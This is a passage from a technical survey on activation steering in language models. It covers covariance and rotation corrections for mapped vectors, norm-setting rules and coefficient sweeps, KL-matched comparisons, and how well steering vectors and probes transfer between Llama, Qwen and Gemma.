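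When the source has fewer dimensions than the target, as it often does when mapping from a smaller model to a larger one, the predictions lie in a subspace of the target space. Their covariance $\hat\Sigma$ then has no inverse, and no linear correction can produce variation outside that subspace. Freirich and colleagues give a version of the formula that adds noise there, but for steering it is probably better to add nothing in those directions. The correction can also be unreliable in directions where the predictions vary only slightly. Where R² is 0.01, it multiplies the predictions by 10, and much of what it enlarges may be sampling noise.

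Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, tested the covariance formula on real activations. They first proved that if only the averages of two groups have to match, the affine map that changes activations least is a shift by the difference between the averages, which is the usual steering vector. Requiring the covariances to match as well leads to $T$. They used both maps to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, changing its last hidden state at every step:

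| Intervention | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 completions | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Match averages | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Match averages and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariance made the intervention stronger but the text less fluent. A longer steering vector would also have reduced toxicity further and made the text somewhat less fluent, so the two maps might compare differently at equal strength.

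The covariance mattered more in another test, where a classifier guessed people's professions from Llama 2 vectors of their biographies. The typical gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.143 to 0.139 with matched averages and to 0.085 with matched covariances. In a third test, on American English dialects, the two maps reduced bias about equally. These experiments all moved real activations between groups, so they don't show how well $T$ repairs predicted vectors, whose low-variance directions may contain mostly error.

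### A rotation instead of a stretched regression

Another option is the orthogonal Procrustes map mentioned earlier, the best-fitting rotation, which can't shrink its inputs. The fit also allows reflections:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\sum_i\|(y_i-\bar y)-Q(x_i-\bar x)\|^2 .$$

The solution is $Q=UV^\top$, where $S_{yx}=UDV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the cross-product matrix from the regression formula. If the target has at least as many dimensions as the source, this map preserves the lengths of source deviations and the angles between them.

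Those lengths are in the source model's units, however. Because activation scale differs so much between models, most pairs need a scaling factor as well:

$$\tilde y=\bar y+s\,Q(x-\bar x).$$

Choosing the scale factor $s$ by least squares shrinks the predictions again. Setting $s$ to the ratio of the typical target deviation to the typical source deviation instead gives them the right overall spread.

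On the fitting data, such a rotation can at best match the error of a stretched regression. Any prediction with the right mean and overall spread has an error of $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the pooled cosine between predicted and real deviations. For least squares, $\rho$ is $R$. No other linear map has a higher $\rho$, because rescaling such a map would give a smaller squared error than least squares, which already has the smallest possible for a linear map.

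A rotation may do better on new text. For two spaces of equal dimension, it has only about half as many free parameters as a full matrix, so it can't overfit as much. It also preserves the relative variance of the source's directions, so a concept with plenty of variance in the source model keeps it, while least squares might shrink it to almost nothing. But if the concept's variance differs between the two models, the rotation will get the length wrong.

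### Linear relation maps and the constant β

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models recall facts, uses a single constant to correct linear maps that underestimate changes, though these maps do not come from regression. The paper covers 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, a linear map approximates the computation $F$ from the subject's activation $s$ at an intermediate layer ("Miles Davis") to the final-layer activation that produces the answer ("trumpet").

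Their map uses the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives that gives the response of each output coordinate to a tiny change in each input coordinate. They computed the Jacobian $J_i$ at each of eight example subjects $s_i$ and averaged:

$$W=\operatorname{mean}_i J_i,\qquad b=\operatorname{mean}_i\,[F(s_i)-J_is_i].$$

$W$ is an average of Jacobians, computed without minimizing squared error over examples, so the length identity doesn't apply and $1/R$ is not the right correction. Multiplying $W$ by a number above 1 might even reduce the error, which it can't do for a least-squares map on its fitting data. A baseline linear regression on eight examples reproduced the model's answers less often than the averaged Jacobian did.

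The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues moved along a straight line from one subject's activation to another's, added up the actual change in the output, and compared it with the change that $W$ predicts. On average, the actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports, 3.1 times for the categories of objects, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for birthplaces guessed from names.

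They blame layer normalization. The model normalizes the subject's activation before using it and normalizes the final activation before predicting a word, so rescaling the input does not rescale the output. A simplified case partly supports this explanation. Suppose $F$ only scaled its input to length one, and two subjects' activations had equal lengths and an angle $\theta$ between them. The Jacobian at either activation would underestimate the distance between the outputs by a factor of $1/\cos^2(\theta/2)$, because it ignores the part of the step that lies along the starting activation.

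That factor is 1.3 at 60 degrees, 2 at 90 and 4 at 120. Activations at one layer often share a large average, so angles near 120 degrees are unlikely and a single normalization probably doesn't explain ratios above 4. The model may also respond less to small changes near an actual subject, where its answer is settled, than halfway between two subjects.

Hernandez and colleagues corrected the map with a constant:

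$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b,$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. They scored it by faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first word of the answer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, average faithfulness was 17% at $\beta=0$, where every subject gets the same answer. It was 43% at $\beta=1$, 59% at 2.25 and 52% at 5. They settled on 2.25 because faithfulness then agreed best with a second score, which measured how well the map could be used to edit the model.

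To edit an answer, they ran the map backwards to find the change in the subject's activation that should produce a different one. Their formula gives this change as $\tfrac1\beta W^{-1}(o'-o)$, where $o$ and $o'$ are the old and new outputs. They left out the division by $\beta$ because longer edits worked better, which made the edits in GPT-J 2.25 times as long as the formula implied. They also used a simplified inverse that ignores the directions in which $W$ is weakest. With the best settings for each relation, the edits changed the answer as intended in 81% of cases on average.

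Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain the benefit of $\beta$ differently. In their version the offset changes with $\beta$ too, and the prediction becomes

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\,[F(s_i)+\beta J_i(s-s_i)].$$

The first term is the average output for the example subjects, called the shared anchor, and only the second term depends on the subject. At $\beta=1$ the anchor dominates, and the map gives nearly the same output for every subject. A larger $\beta$ amplifies the subject-specific part, which corresponds to enlarging only the deviation from the mean.

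The two formulas differ by $(\beta-1)\operatorname{mean}_i(J_is_i)$, which is the same vector for every subject. For example, if activations were single numbers, with an average subject of 3, an average output of 10 and a slope of 2, then $b=4$. With $\beta=2$, the formula of Hernandez and colleagues gives $2\cdot2\cdot3+4=16$ for the average subject, and that of Rohweder and colleagues gives 10. For a subject of 4, they give 20 and 14. Both formulas double the difference between the two outputs from 2 to 4, but only the second keeps the average output at 10. The choice doesn't affect a displacement, but it can change which word a whole predicted activation produces.

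The two papers also choose $\beta$ differently. Hernandez and colleagues fix it once for each model and tune only the layer and the rank of the inverse for each relation. Rohweder and colleagues choose it for each relation from six values between 0.5 and 5, and mistakenly describe this as the earlier paper's procedure. They acknowledge that they choose it on the same subjects they use for scoring, so their faithfulness figures may be somewhat too high. The sublayers of their main model, OLMo 3, take the state as input without normalizing it first, so an explanation based on normalized inputs fits that model less well than one based on the anchor.

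A constant tuned on one set of relations may not suit others in the same model. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) also used GPT-J but took its relations from a collection of word analogies, for which the best $\beta$ was 7. Dropping the offset and using $Ws$ alone reached 90% faithfulness on relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, compared with 95% for the full formula. On other relations it reached 40%, compared with 61%.

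As $\beta$ grows, the effect approaches that of dropping the offset $b$. Once $\beta Ws$ is much longer than $b$, the offset hardly affects the direction of the sum, and normalization removes the length before the model predicts a word. A large $\beta$ therefore does little harm when the answer depends almost entirely on the subject, as it does with word forms, but it makes the shared offset's contribution negligible when the answer depends on that too.

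## Norm-matching rules and coefficient sweeps

Most steering experiments keep a predicted vector's direction, set its length by a simple rule rather than calculating it from the vector's R² or covariance, and try several coefficients until the output changes as intended. The rule determines what a coefficient means, and so whether a value that works at one token or in one model will also work elsewhere.

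### Five rules for the length

Let $v$ be a displacement predicted by the regression, before any rescaling, and let $w=v/\|v\|$ be the unit vector in the same direction. The current state $h$ has length $H$, and activations at that layer have average length $\bar H$. The last rule also uses $q$, the unit vector along the part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$.

The table shows each rule applied to two predicted displacements, of lengths 8 and 2, at two tokens whose states have lengths 100 and 200. The displacements are perpendicular to both states, and $\bar H$ is 150. Each pair of angles gives the turn of the length-100 state, then the turn of the length-200 state.

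| Rule | New state | Setting | Turn, vector of length 8 | Turn, vector of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | $h+av$ | $a=2.5$ | 11.3°, 5.7° | 2.9°, 1.4° |
| Unit vector times a constant | $h+cw$ | $c=20$ | 11.3°, 5.7° | 11.3°, 5.7° |
| Unit vector times a fraction of the layer's average norm | $h+a\bar H w$ | $a=0.2$ | 16.7°, 8.5° | 16.7°, 8.5° |
| Unit vector times a fraction of the current norm | $h+aHw$ | $a=0.2$ | 11.3°, 11.3° | 11.3°, 11.3° |
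| Rotation to a chosen cosine | $H(\gamma w+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,q)$ | $\gamma=0.2$ | 11.5°, 11.5° | 11.5°, 11.5° |

Only the raw coefficient keeps the predicted length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately uses this rule so that the data determine each vector's length. With predicted vectors, the rule also keeps the shrinkage from regression, so a coefficient that worked for a measured vector may be too small for a predicted one.

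Dividing by $\|v\|$ removes the shrinkage, but it also removes the relative size of different displacements, so a small edit to a description gets the same push as a large one. It also hides a small $\|v\|$, which warns that the map may have captured almost nothing. If both vectors in the example contain a random error of length 1, scaling them to length 20 enlarges the error to 2.5 in the first and to 10 in the second. Recording $\|v\|$ before the division preserves the warning and requires no extra computation.

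A constant vector length suits only the tokens for which the experimenter chose it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) based its constants on average norms over prompt tokens, which were about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. In Qwen, the states of generated tokens averaged only about 840, so adding a vector of length 1,000 lengthened them by 57% instead of the 18% expected from the prompt average. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, it turns the state by 50 degrees instead of the expected 32.

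Papers differ in which vectors they average at a layer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by a chosen fraction of the average norm of activations that lack the behaviour. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their own average length at that layer and reports the added length as a fraction of the average activation norm. In the example, Raj's rule would rescale both displacements to length 5, and a coefficient of 4 would add 20 units, or 13% of $\bar H$. If the average came from real displacements in the target model, this rule would give a predicted vector a realistic length, though not necessarily the right one for its concept.

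Adding a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the current activation's norm rotates every activation perpendicular to that vector by the same angle. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, as do Sadeghi and Becker. It does not make coefficients fully comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker had to use fractions ten times smaller for Gemma than for Llama and Qwen. They point to Gemma's much larger norm, but the rule already multiplies by the norm, so that can't be the whole reason. A large component shared by all of Gemma's activations would explain the difference, because it would increase their norm without distinguishing one text from another.

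Rotation keeps the state's length and discards the predicted vector's length. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales the state to length one, rotates it, and restores its original length. *Angular Steering* (2025) confines the rotation to a plane, leaving the part of the state outside the plane unchanged. Setting the same cosine at every token also discards information about how strongly each state already expressed the concept. With a target cosine of $\gamma=0.2$, a state that started at a cosine of 0.3 would turn away from the concept. The learned mixing rule used with protein and molecule embeddings is another norm-preserving rotation.

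An equal turn at every token is not always desirable. Aparin and Gaintseva compared a fixed rotation with adding a fixed vector and then restoring the state's length:

$$h\leftarrow H\,\frac{h+cw}{\|h+cw\|}.$$

Both methods preserve the norm, but the fixed rotation gave much higher perplexity at high strengths. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) instead vary the strength by content. They train a classifier to tell unwanted text from neutral text and multiply the change at each token by the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1.

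### Designing a sweep

A sweep repeats the same test at several coefficients, including zero. Sadeghi and Becker used six fractions of the current norm, from 0.02 to 0.8, each about twice the last. This spacing suits predicted vectors, which may have shrunk by an unknown amount, because five values that each double the last cover a 16-fold range. Raj used nine evenly spaced values from −2 to 2. The negative values test whether reversing the vector reverses the effect.

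Each coefficient needs at least two scores, one for the intended effect and one for damage. The effect score might be the log-odds of positive against negative words, the probability of one of two answers, or another model's rating of the generated text. The damage score might be perplexity on ordinary text, or the result of a benchmark that can reveal a loss of knowledge or reasoning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects in two Gemma models and found that the ranking of steering methods depended on the side effect measured.

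The data for choosing a coefficient must be separate from the data for the final score. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the steering effect. At that layer, Raj picked the coefficient with the largest effect whose cost on three benchmarks stayed within a limit. The cost was the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then froze the choice and tested it on new data. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction:

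| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Passed both the effect and damage tests on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The average effect was nearly the same on the selection data (0.125) and the new data (0.124). Most failures occurred on the damage test, although sampling error accounts for some of those at the strictest limit.

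Passing did not rule out damage elsewhere. At the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10 points, though only 14 of the 56 individual drops were larger than sampling error could explain. Some effects measured on multiple-choice questions also did not appear in free text. Steering for and against sycophancy moved free-text answers in the expected directions, but steering against hallucination raised it as much as steering for it did.

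### No effect, useful range, breakdown

As the coefficient grows, the output usually hardly changes at first, then shows the concept in fluent text, and finally breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified language model. Each prompt has its own freely trainable vector, which a matrix turns into next-token probabilities. They assume that these probabilities match the training data exactly and that each token belongs to one concept.

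Take a steering vector made from two averages. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the concept's prompts minus its average log-probability after the other prompts. If $p_0$ is the unsteered probability, it follows that steering with coefficient $a$ gives

$$p_a(z)=\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{aM(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z')\,e^{aM(z')}}.$$

Suppose only three words can follow a prompt. "Table" has $M=0$, while "smile" and "happiness" belong to the concept of joy and have $M=1$ and $M=2$:

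| Coefficient | "Table" | "Smile" | "Happiness" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 99.6% |

The total follows a sigmoid curve. The probability of "smile" rises and then falls, because a word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises with the coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow such a "bump" and that the concept's tokens peak at larger coefficients than the others. The useful coefficients are those that make the concept likely without concentrating its probability on a few words.

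The theory also suggests why such a range exists. Near zero, the model's prediction error rises with the square of the coefficient, while the log-odds between two words change in direct proportion to it. Halving a small coefficient therefore halves the change in log-odds but cuts the added error to a quarter. A vector at 40% of its proper length multiplies every $M$ by 0.4, which stretches the curve by a factor of 2.5 along the coefficient axis without otherwise changing it.

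The researchers tested twelve concepts in real transformers. For the concept curve, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoid. Some dipped where punctuation became the most likely next token. The curve for "evil" in a small Gemma model dipped after an early spike, largely because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of the spike.

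Prediction error on a million tokens of web text had the expected U shape around a coefficient of zero, then levelled off at very large coefficients. The simplified model has no normalization, so its probability instead collapses onto the words with the highest $M$.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance, measured as prediction error in a model that already fits its data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that weak steering could still improve some benchmark scores unrelated to its target. To choose a coefficient, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest value before clear breakdown, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps damage within a set limit.

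### Comparison at equal side effect

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at a fixed side effect, measured on neutral sentences by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$K=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_z p_0(z\mid x)\log\frac{p_0(z\mid x)}{p_a(z\mid x)}.$$

Here $X$ is the set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_a$ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. $K$ is zero if steering changes nothing. They measured it on 200 Wikipedia sentences at each of the six strengths. The budget was the $K$ that the ordinary difference of averages produced at a strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma. They estimated each direction's effect at that budget by interpolating between the two nearest strengths.

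They interpolated in $\sqrt K$, and a formula in Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), *SteerCheck*, explains why. If a unit vector $w$ has a small coefficient $c$,

$$K\approx\tfrac12c^2\,w^\top F w,\qquad \text{effect}\approx c\,w\cdot g .$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour score. Since $\sqrt K$ is proportional to $c$, the effect is roughly a straight line in $\sqrt K$. Eliminating $c$ gives

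$$\text{effect}\approx\sqrt{2K}\;\frac{w\cdot g}{\sqrt{w^\top F w}} .$$

The predicted length does not appear, so a comparison at equal $K$ ignores norm shrinkage and tests only direction.

Comparing directions at equal $K$ can also reverse a ranking made at equal norm. Suppose direction A has $w\cdot g=3$ and $w^\top Fw=9$, and direction B has $w\cdot g=2$ and $w^\top Fw=1$. At a length of 0.1, A has an effect of 0.3 and B has an effect of 0.2, but $K$ is 0.045 for A and 0.005 for B. At an equal $K$ of 0.02, A's effect is 0.2 and B's is 0.4.

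Luo and colleagues set every coefficient using only neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour scores, so the choice could not favour any direction's result. They then compared an anti-sycophancy vector in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 960 other directions at nearly equal $K$. Random directions had 26% of the vector's effect on average, while directions about 73 degrees away from it had 73%. At equal side effect, a vector with a large error in direction can therefore keep most of its effect, at least for this behaviour and layer.

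Raj, by contrast, found almost no average effect from random directions, even at equal $K$. The results may differ because Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, which would cancel a general drift that any disturbance causes. Luo and colleagues measured movement in one direction only, so they would have counted such a drift as an effect.

Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that equal $K$ on neutral text does not guarantee equal damage on the task. Their best steering directions stayed in the same region when they varied the budget from a quarter of its original value to four times that value. They used the same kind of budget to test vectors transferred between models.

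### Equal norm and equal output change give different answers

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of control matters. They used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". For a few sparse-autoencoder features, they added the difference between the two sentences' feature weights to the second sentence's activations, which pushed the model towards the first sentence's next word.

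The researchers took the reference weights from the autoencoder's own encoder. Refitting the same features by least squares gave slightly different weights, and so a slightly different vector at each token. They rescaled these alternative vectors to match the reference in norm or in KL divergence, then measured the remaining difference between the two effects in logits (the model's raw scores for words).

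On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the average gap was 0.181 logits with equal total norm and 0.021 with equal KL. The reference made the first sentence's answer outrank the other on 175 inputs. The norm-matched version did so on 164 of these and on one other input, while the KL-matched version produced the same ranking as the reference on all 304.

The controls ranked differently for gender agreement ("himself" or "herself") in a Gemma model. On the 24 inputs that allowed a full comparison, the gap was 0.012 with norms matched at each token, 0.047 with equal KL and 0.085 with equal total norm. The alternative vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the reference but distributed their length differently across tokens, which a single scaling factor can't correct. Twenty-four inputs are too few to establish a general order, but the reversal shows that neither control is always closer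 to the reference.

Zhang and colleagues also built vectors that matched the reference's norm at every token but were less aligned with its direction. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, these vectors' effects differed from the reference's by 0.752 logits on average. Matching KL divergence reduced the average difference to 0.028 logits on the 478 of 504 inputs where a match was possible.

These results favour KL partly because the researchers matched it separately for each input, on the same output they then scored. Leaving the two answer words out of the KL raised the gap on the Llama inputs only to 0.029, but on gender agreement the refitted vectors then agreed less well with the reference than they did without rescaling. When the researchers instead used other sentences to choose one coefficient for the norm-matched vectors, the gap in the larger Gemma model fell only from 0.876 to 0.704,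 and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. Choosing a steering coefficient in advance is more like this last test.

### What separate tuning hides and creates

Tuning the coefficient separately for each map can hide a difference in length. Suppose two maps predict the same direction, but one predicts a displacement of length 10 and the other a displacement of length 4. If the best length to add is 20, tuning gives coefficients of 2 and 5, and the added vectors are identical. This is appropriate for comparing directions, but it doesn't show that the second vector steers less at its predicted length.

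Tuning the coefficient can also hide an error in direction if only the target effect is scored. A vector of length 40 at 60 degrees to the true displacement has the same component along that displacement as a vector of length 20 in the correct direction. It also adds a perpendicular component of about 35 units, which may show up only in the damage score.

A grid with too narrow a range creates differences between methods instead. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) chooses each method's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3. On that grid, the map whose displacement has length 4 could add at most 12 units, so it would seem to steer worse even though its direction is just as good. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), the most frequently chosen coefficients were 3 and 1, the largest and smallest sizes in the grid, so some of the best values may have been outside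 it.

Trying more settings also inflates the best score more. If ten equally good settings have scores with independent random errors of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With a hundred settings, the excess is about 2.5 points. A method with more settings to tune therefore gains an advantage unless the final score comes from new data.

Tuning can change how steering methods rank, as results from Xenos and colleagues show. Their method removes from a steering vector the directions in which other concepts vary, and it has two settings besides the coefficient. They tuned every method separately for each concept, by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts. On a personality test with Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 83.1 and Linear-AcT, the strongest alternative, scored 82.9. With the two extra settings fixed at default values, their method scored 80.1.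 On the same test with Gemma 2 9B, their method scored 82.4 when fully tuned and 76.5 with the defaults, compared with 77.2 for the plain difference of averages.

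## Evidence from predicted directions added to activations

The cleanest evidence on predicted steering vectors comes from Sadeghi and Becker, who mapped vectors between three language models, scaled each mapped vector to length one, and compared effects at a fixed level of side effects. Because the scaling discards the predicted length, their maps could fail only by giving the wrong direction. Other studies kept the predicted length or mapped a displacement together with the regression's offset, so their successes are harder to interpret.

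### Transfer between three models

The ridge maps connect a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with one map for each of the six ordered pairs. Sadeghi and Becker fitted them on neutral text, without labels for the two concepts they later tested, truthfulness and sentiment. For each concept, they transferred a probe and the mean difference, which is the usual steering vector made from two averages. A probe is a direction $w$ for detecting a concept. The larger $w\cdot h$ is, the more likely the text behind the activation $h$ is to express the concept.

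The two kinds of vector need different matrices. A mean difference $\delta$ from model A goes forward into model B as $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe from A has to read B's activations, so it relies on the reverse map, which predicts A's activations from B's:

$$w\cdot h_A \;\approx\; w\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b) \;=\; (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The transferred probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. The constant shifts every score by the same amount and can't change their order.

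The measure for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Each transferred vector gets a ratio that compares it with the target model's own:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}}=\frac{\text{AUROC of transferred probe}-0.5}{\text{AUROC of own probe}-0.5},\qquad \rho_{\text{steer}}=\frac{\text{effect of transferred mean difference}}{\text{effect of own mean difference}}.$$

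For sentiment, the effect is the change in the odds of positive words. For truthfulness, it is the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the best false one.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: R² | Probe kept | Steering kept | Sentiment: R² | Probe kept | Steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.16 | 81% | 64% | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.26 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
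| Qwen → Llama | 0.14 | 83% | 54% | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.15 | 91% | 62% | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.13 | 89% | 69% | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

R² here measures how well the forward map fits the texts that carried the concept. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its effect, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

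The result is weaker under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set before the experiment, which count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and a ratio below 0.5 as weak sharing. Only Llama → Gemma for truthfulness shares the probe but not the steering vector. Two sentiment pairs, Llama → Qwen and Gemma → Qwen, share both. The other nine are inconclusive because their steering ratios fall between the thresholds. No pair could have counted as sharing neither, because that also required a map whose R² on the concept texts was at least 0.8 times its R² on neutral text, and the best map reached 0.67 times.

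The gap between probes and steering vectors is also less certain than it looks from the result in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and the targets' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98. At scores that high, a probe can lose a third of the separation between the two classes and still keep about 85% of its AUROC above chance. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation, measured in standard deviations, which is higher than the steering ratio in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All 12 comparisons also involve the same three models, so they are not independent.

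The gap was wider for a third concept, "unknown". To get its vector, activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, are averaged over questions for which none of the model's six answers was right. The average over questions with at least one right answer is then subtracted. Adding the vector makes the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions that Llama had answered wrongly and inconsistently, its own vector raised abstentions by 44 percentage points, while the vectors from Qwen and Gemma raised them by 13 and 14 points. Across the six pairs, transferred vectors kept 30% to 79% of the effect, while transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance.

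### Why length cannot explain the loss

Scaling to length one removes any uniform shortening, and Sadeghi and Becker chose the strength based on the side effect, so the length of the predicted vector did not affect the ratios. Uneven shrinkage could still have affected them, but only by introducing an error in direction, which a larger coefficient doesn't correct.

One of their controls changed the matrix but kept the source vector and the side effect the same. They sent the mean difference through the probe's matrix, $M_{B\to A}^\top$, instead of the forward matrix, $M_{A\to B}$. Gemma's truthfulness vector kept 62% of the effect in Llama and 69% in Qwen with the forward matrix, but −13% and −3% with the probe's matrix, so it no longer steered. The forward matrix did better in all 12 comparisons.

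Direction makes a large difference within a single model too. The study also measured a family of unit vectors

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within each class. A small $\lambda$ plays down directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which helps detection. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. Detection worked best with $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance per dimension. For truthfulness, a vector with $\lambda$ at that value had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect at the same side effect. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths.

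This weakness is partly explained if only the component of the added vector along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour. The fraction of the full effect achieved is then the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by the factor by which the push can be increased before reaching the side-effect limit. The best-detecting directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, and the limit allowed only 1.3 to 1.5 times the push. For truthfulness, this rule predicts 38% of the full effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen, where the measured values were 21% and 25%. It fails in Gemma, where it predicts 33% but the measured value was 64%.

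In 10 of the 12 transfers, the mapped mean difference had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target's own, an angle of 36 to 58 degrees. Errors of that size could account for most of the missing effect. However, the cosine was not a reliable guide to the effect in the two sentiment transfers into Gemma. Their mapped vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference but still produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's own sentiment vector is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.63, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Members of the $w_\lambda$ family that give less weight to those directions agreed much better across models. Their cosines with Gemma's own vectors at a matching $\lambda$ reached 0.50 when mapped from Llama and 0.64 when mapped from Qwen.

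R² does not predict the steering ratio any better. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the highest R² on the concept texts but the lowest steering ratios. Sentiment had a higher average R² than truthfulness (0.32 against 0.18) and a higher average steering ratio (75% against 58%), but with only two concepts this may be a coincidence.

It is unclear how much of the directional error comes from the maps and how much from real differences between the models. A rotation fitted on the same neutral text would be a useful comparison, since it doesn't favour the directions that are easiest to predict. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one but used it only for probes, where it matched the ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases and did worse in the two sentiment transfers into Gemma. Transfer doesn't have to weaken steering. When they replaced the mean difference with the member of the family whose $\lambda$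 is ten times the average within-class variance per dimension, the sentiment vectors from Llama and Gemma steered Qwen 1.1 and 1.2 times as strongly as Qwen's own mean difference did.

### From a smaller Gemma to a larger one

Bello and colleagues tested an easier case, transfer within one model family. They mapped layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model onto layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter one. They recommend pairing layers at a similar relative depth, but the smaller model has 26 layers and the larger one 42, so the source layer is much nearer its model's output than the target layer is. They trained one map for the base models and another for the chat models, and a third of the chat map's training data came from conversations. They fitted both maps by gradient descent, with four passes over the data, instead of using the closed-form solution.

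As written, their objective is the average distance between prediction and target, not the average squared distance. This changes the length identity only slightly. Setting the derivative for a common scaling factor to zero now gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\hat y_i\cdot e_i}{\|e_i\|}=0,$$

so the identity holds with each example weighted by $1/\|e_i\|$. The predictions are still shorter than the targets on this weighted average. They divided each mapped vector by its length and swept the coefficient over a range of values that included zero, so shrinkage could not have weakened the steering directly.

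In the refusal test, the mapped vector had about the same effect on the 9-billion-parameter chat model as the vector measured in that model. GPT-4.1 rated 15 answers at each strength as harmless or harmful. With so few answers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of effect.

Their larger test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. They measured how strongly the 9-billion-parameter model preferred one answer to each question, once with its own vector and once with the mapped one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across traits. Part of this agreement is automatic. At a coefficient of zero, both sets come from the same unsteered model, so the correlation is 1 whatever the map does. At small coefficients, differences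 between the questions keep it high. A mapped vector with half the proper effect on every question would also produce a high correlation. The ratio of the two average changes in preference would have been more informative.

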